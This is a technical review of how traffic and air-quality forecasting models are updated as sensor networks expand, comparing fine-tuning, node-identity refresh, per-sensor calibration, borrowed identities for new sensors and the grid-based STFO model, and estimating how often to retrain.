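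Fine-tuning on new sensors alone makes predictions better for those sensors but worse for the rest. Among the seven methods that ran in all nine districts, it had the lowest error on new sensors in six. But in every district, its error on the whole network was higher than that of fine-tuning on all sensors. Training on the new sensors may overwrite what the model learned about the old ones, or the model may become outdated as traffic at the old sensors changes. The results do not show which explanation is right.

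Yin, Xue and colleagues found that adding sensors to the training data hardly affected forecasts for the old ones. For each year from 2018 to 2025, they trained models both on that year's full catalogue and on only the sensors present in all eight years, then compared the errors on those sensors.

| District and update | Trained on long-lived sensors only | Trained on the full catalogue |
|---|---|---|
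| PEMS05, retraining | 12.80 | 12.71 |
| PEMS05, fine-tuning | 12.54 | 12.45 |
| PEMS06, retraining | 13.23 | 13.25 |
| PEMS06, fine-tuning | 12.88 | 12.99 |

All four differences are below 1 per cent, and they go in both directions. An operator can therefore include new sensors without harming the forecasts for old ones. The same model also covers the rest of the network, which is 58 per cent of the 2025 catalogue in PEMS05. Adding neighbouring sensors does little to improve the forecasts for old ones, perhaps because a detector's own recent readings already contain most of what this model can use to forecast the next hour. The test covers only two districts and one type of model, and a model that makes better use of neighbouring readings might benefit more.

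Accurate records of sensor locations seem to matter more for new sensors. The main experiments built some graphs with coordinates recorded years after the forecasts. A separate test on PEMS04 used only coordinates available at the time and removed all links to sensors without them. Error rose by 2.7 per cent across all sensors and by 11.4 per cent on new ones. These increases probably overstate the problem, because the test used only four of the archive's coordinate files. In the 2014 catalogue, 1,898 of 2,750 sensors had no usable position, although the full set of files contains a position for every sensor.

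### Which parameters become outdated

Updating a whole model may be unnecessary if only part of it is outdated. Many traffic forecasting models use one set of weights for all sensors, plus a separate learned vector, called a *node identity*, for each sensor. The shared weights can represent how congestion usually develops, and the node identity can represent what is particular to one location, such as a heavy morning peak.

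Yin, Lin and colleagues tested which of these parts needs updating. They took STAEFormer models trained five years earlier and applied them to six Californian districts in 2020 and 2025. Each update used about seven days of recent data, while the comparison model was trained on about 19 days of data from the target year. All models, including the comparison model, also received a correction for each sensor, described below.

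| Update to the five-year-old model | Error above that of the current model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | – |
| Output layer only | 14.8% | 16% |
| Small learned adjustment to the inputs | 13.0% | 27% |
| Shared weights only | 7.8% | 56% |
| Node identities only | 2.5% | 86% |
| All parameters | 1.8% | 90% |

Updating only the node identities gave an error within 0.7 per cent of that from full fine-tuning. A new model trained from scratch on the same seven days had an error 12.3 per cent above the current model's, so keeping the old shared weights still helped. The current model had more data from the target year, which may explain some of the remaining 2.5 per cent gap.

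Refreshing the identities in these models changes about 70 per cent of the parameters (1.41 million of 2.01 million), so the result does not mean that a small update is enough. It also saves little time. One pass through the data takes about 82 per cent as long as in full fine-tuning, because the computer still has to trace errors back through the frozen part of the network. The main practical advantage is that the shared part of the model stays the same, which should make an update easier to check and reverse.

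The old models were less accurate for familiar sensors as well as unfamiliar ones. They already had identities for 81 per cent of the sensors, and refreshing closed 85 per cent of the gap for these and 88 per cent for the others. In PEMS12 in 2020, the old model's median error exceeded the current model's by 13 per cent for sensors with existing identities and by 18 per cent for the rest. Changes at existing locations therefore seem to matter at least as much as added sensors, though the changes could be in the traffic or in the detectors.

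### Other architectures and older models

Identity refresh also works for other architectures, although their old models have less to recover. The next comparison covers eight districts.

| Architecture | Old model, error above current | After refresh | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAEFormer | 18.0% | 3.3% | 82% |
| STID | 4.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| Graph WaveNet | 9.1% | 1.1% | 88% |

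STID is a simpler network that learns one vector for each sensor. Graph WaveNet learns two vectors for each sensor and uses them to determine which sensors influence each other. It multiplies the first vector of one sensor by the second vector of another, and treats a large positive product as a strong link. Updating the vectors therefore also updates the links.

The benchmark's version of STAEFormer does not receive the time of day or the day of the week, so its identities might have become outdated because they were storing each location's daily traffic profile. When the researchers added both inputs and retrained the models, the five-year gap fell from 20.5 to 14.0 per cent. Refreshing the identities closed 90 per cent of the remaining gap, so the missing inputs explain only part of the effect.

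The gap was 18.3 per cent for five-year-old models and not much larger for older ones, at 21.7 per cent after ten years and 21.2 per cent after fifteen. Refreshing the models closed between 85 and 91 per cent of the gap. The figures for different ages come from different target years, so they do not trace the ageing of a single model, but they suggest that much of the loss occurs within the first five years.

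### Calibration with delayed outcomes

EvoST, the full method of Yin, Lin and colleagues, combines identity refresh with a *calibrator* for each sensor, which learns from recent errors how to correct the next forecast:

corrected forecast = b + s · Θᵀz

Here b is the model's forecast, s is a fixed scale, and z is a list of 29 numbers: the 12 forecast values, the last 12 readings, four summaries of those readings, and a constant. Each sensor has its own fitted table of coefficients, Θ. If a detector's readings are always 10 per cent higher than the forecasts, the calibrator can learn a coefficient of 0.1 on the forecast, which turns a forecast of 50 vehicles into 55.

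The calibrator can use a forecast only after its outcomes are known, so the complete error of a forecast made at 8:00 for the next hour is available at 9:00. In the experiments, the calibrators processed these errors in batches, about every five hours. They use *recursive least squares*, which updates the coefficients from each new error without refitting from scratch. A forgetting factor λ reduces the influence of older errors: an error from k updates ago has weight λᵏ. With λ = 0.99, the effective memory is about 100 forecasts, or eight hours of traffic, and the calibrator's validation error was 4 to 6 per cent above that of the best setting. With λ = 0.999, which corresponds to about three and a half days, the difference was less than 1 per cent.

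Calibration accounts for much of the improvement in old models. Without it, the five-year-old model's error was 47.9 per cent higher than the current model's; with both models calibrated, it was 17.7 per cent higher. Calibration was less necessary for the refreshed model, since its error was 1.5 per cent lower than the current model's even without it.

For models that are already up to date, calibration reduces error more than refreshing identities does. On ten networks with models trained for the same year, refreshing alone reduced the error by 3.7 per cent, calibration alone by 8.7 per cent and both together by 9.4 per cent. EvoST had the lowest error on all ten networks among the methods trained only on traffic data. But unlike most of the others, it kept learning from outcomes during the test, so its lead does not show that refreshing identities is better than those methods.

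The method also needs enough recent data. The next table shows how much each model's error exceeds the current model's, with all models calibrated.

| Recent data for the update | Old identities | Refreshed identities |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 20.8% | 21.4% |
| About 21 hours | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| About 3.6 days | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| About 7.1 days | 17.7% | 2.6% |

With less than a day of data, keeping the old identities and only calibrating worked better. This is plausible because a few hours of data cannot show a location's daily pattern. The approach stopped being better somewhere between one day and three and a half days of data.

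### Borrowed identities for new sensors

A sensor installed this morning has no identity and too little data to learn one. EvoST lets it borrow from established sensors with similar readings. Over the few hours that the new sensor u has been working, the method calculates its distance from each established sensor v:

d(u,v) = average of (reading of u − reading of v)²

It then gives the new sensor the average identity of the five closest sensors. If the new sensor counts 40, 60 and 50 vehicles, a sensor that counts 42, 58 and 51 at the same times has a distance of 3. One that counts 80, 120 and 100 has a distance of about 2,567, although its traffic rises and falls in the same proportions. The method therefore tends to select roads with a similar volume of traffic as well as a similar pattern.

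In the test, each new sensor collected about five hours of readings before being assigned a borrowed identity. The borrowed identity gave an error 7.0 per cent lower than the average identity of all established sensors, and 5.0 per cent lower than an identity learned from the same five hours. Borrowing from adjacent sensors on the road network was only 0.8 per cent better than using the overall average. Adjacent sensors may record different traffic, for instance when one is on a motorway and the other on its exit.

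Borrowing is only a temporary solution. New sensors that kept their borrowed identities had an error 11.5 per cent above that of a model trained in the target year. Refitting all identities after about three and a half days reduced this gap to 3.6 per cent. Refitting only the new sensors' identities reduced it to 3.8 per cent, but established sensors then had an error 0.8 per cent above that of their own reference model, compared with 0.3 per cent when all identities were refitted.

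### Forecasting without sensor-specific parameters

STFO, the model in *More Sensors Only One Field* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has no node identities, so it does not have to create one for each new sensor. It treats traffic or air pollution as a continuous field that the sensors sample at scattered points. STFO first converts each sensor's recent readings into a code, using the same weights for every sensor. It then computes a value at each point of a fixed grid as a weighted average of all the codes. A sensor at distance r from the grid point has a weight proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and training sets the range σ.

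If one sensor is at a grid point and another is σ away from it, their shares of the average are 62 and 38 per cent. Adding a third sensor 2σ from the point changes the shares to 57, 35 and 8 per cent. The new sensor slightly changes the value at the grid point, but the grid and the number of parameters stay the same.

The model then calculates how the field will develop. One part handles broad patterns across the area, and another adapts to the current readings. To forecast for a sensor, STFO takes the field's value at that location and adds it to a forecast based on the sensor's own recent history. Before training, the history-based forecast repeats the last reading.

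The argument for this design is that new sensors change how a network observes traffic more than they change the traffic. In one Californian data set, a single expansion changed up to 72 per cent of the links in a graph that connects each sensor to its nearest neighbours, but the average correlation between sensors at a given distance shifted by no more than 0.031 between periods. These figures support the argument, although an average can stay constant while the relations between particular pairs of sensors change.

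Xie and colleagues tested STFO on three growing networks and fine-tuned all its parameters in each new period. The table compares STFO with DOL, a strong competing method that keeps adapting during use.

| Network | Sensors | Periods | Average error compared with DOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-Stream, traffic | 655 to 871 | 7 years | −8.4% |
| CA-Stream, traffic | 480 to 1,698 | 4 months | −4.7% |

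STFO's gains over DOL were largest for the longest forecasts. On the third network, AIR-Stream, which grew from 1,087 to 1,202 air-quality stations over four years, STFO's advantage was small. The errors for the longest forecasts were 25.4 for the largest version of STFO and 25.8 for DOL. Larger versions were not consistently better than smaller ones on this network. Training takes little time or memory, at about three seconds per pass through the PEMS-Stream data and one gigabyte for the largest version.

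On AIR-Stream, the researchers also tested new stations before any fine-tuning on data from the current period. STFO had a lower error than two competing models in most of these comparisons, and fine-tuning then improved its forecasts for both old and new stations. The evidence is limited because the three expansions added 67, 39 and 9 stations. The model also needs some recent readings from a new station before it can forecast for that station.

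STFO still depends partly on the sensor layout. It assigns coordinates based on the current set of sensors, so an old sensor's position on the grid can move when new ones arrive. All three networks only gained sensors, so the tests do not show what happens when sensors disappear. Because the model has no identity for each sensor, it cannot store a lasting trait of one instrument, such as an offset, and has to infer it from recent readings each time. The two papers do not compare STFO with EvoST, and the main tests of STFO update it every period, so it is unclear whether a field model would lose accuracy more slowly over five years without updates.

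### When to retrain

The experiments with these models follow fixed schedules, mostly yearly, and do not establish how often an operator should update. As a rough estimate, if the calibrated error of an old model rose evenly by 17.7 per cent over five years, it would rise by about 0.3 per cent a month, and the error of a model retrained every January would average 1.8 per cent higher than that of a current one. If the error rises fastest at first, as the results for older models suggest, the average difference would be larger.

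More frequent updates reduce this loss but cost more. Let a be the monthly rise in error, T the number of months between updates and c the cost of one update, expressed in the same units as a month of extra error. The average monthly cost is then

a·T/2 + c/T

which is lowest when T = √(2c/a). Suppose an operator regards one update as equally costly as a month with 2.4 per cent more error. With a at 0.3 per cent, the best interval is four months. If updates cost four times as much, it doubles to eight months.

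Updating a model for these networks takes little computing time. On PEMS04, one yearly update takes about four minutes with retraining and two with fine-tuning. In EvoST's annual tests, refreshing and calibrating one network for one year took about five minutes on average. Checking a new model before it goes into service probably costs an operator much more than the computing.

The delay before outcomes arrive limits how quickly an update can help. Traffic counts arrive within the hour, so after a sudden change an operator could refresh the identities in about four days. Until then, calibration can correct part of the error. If outcomes take six weeks, as they might at the forest station, both remedies start six weeks later.

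Forgetting matters less in these benchmarks than it might in practice. Several of the methods try to prevent it, for instance by mixing examples from earlier periods into the new training data. In every district, one of them, TrafficStream, had a higher error on the whole network than simple fine-tuning on all sensors. But the Californian benchmark tests each year's model only on that year, so forgetting earlier years does not in itself raise the measured error. Nearly all the tasks also use data from January, so they cannot show whether a model updated in July would forget winter traffic patterns, or how well a model trained in January forecasts the summer holidays. An operator who updates several times a year should therefore include data from the same season of earlier years.

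Traffic operators can also decide when to update a deployed model by comparing its errors each day with those from repeating the last reading and those from a copy fine-tuned on recent data. If the fine-tuned copy is clearly better for several days, the update is worthwhile. If even repeating the last reading is better, as it was for the frozen models in PEMS04 and PEMS05, the operator should replace the model at once. This comparison cannot reveal a detector that has begun to miscount, because the forecasts are checked against its faulty readings.
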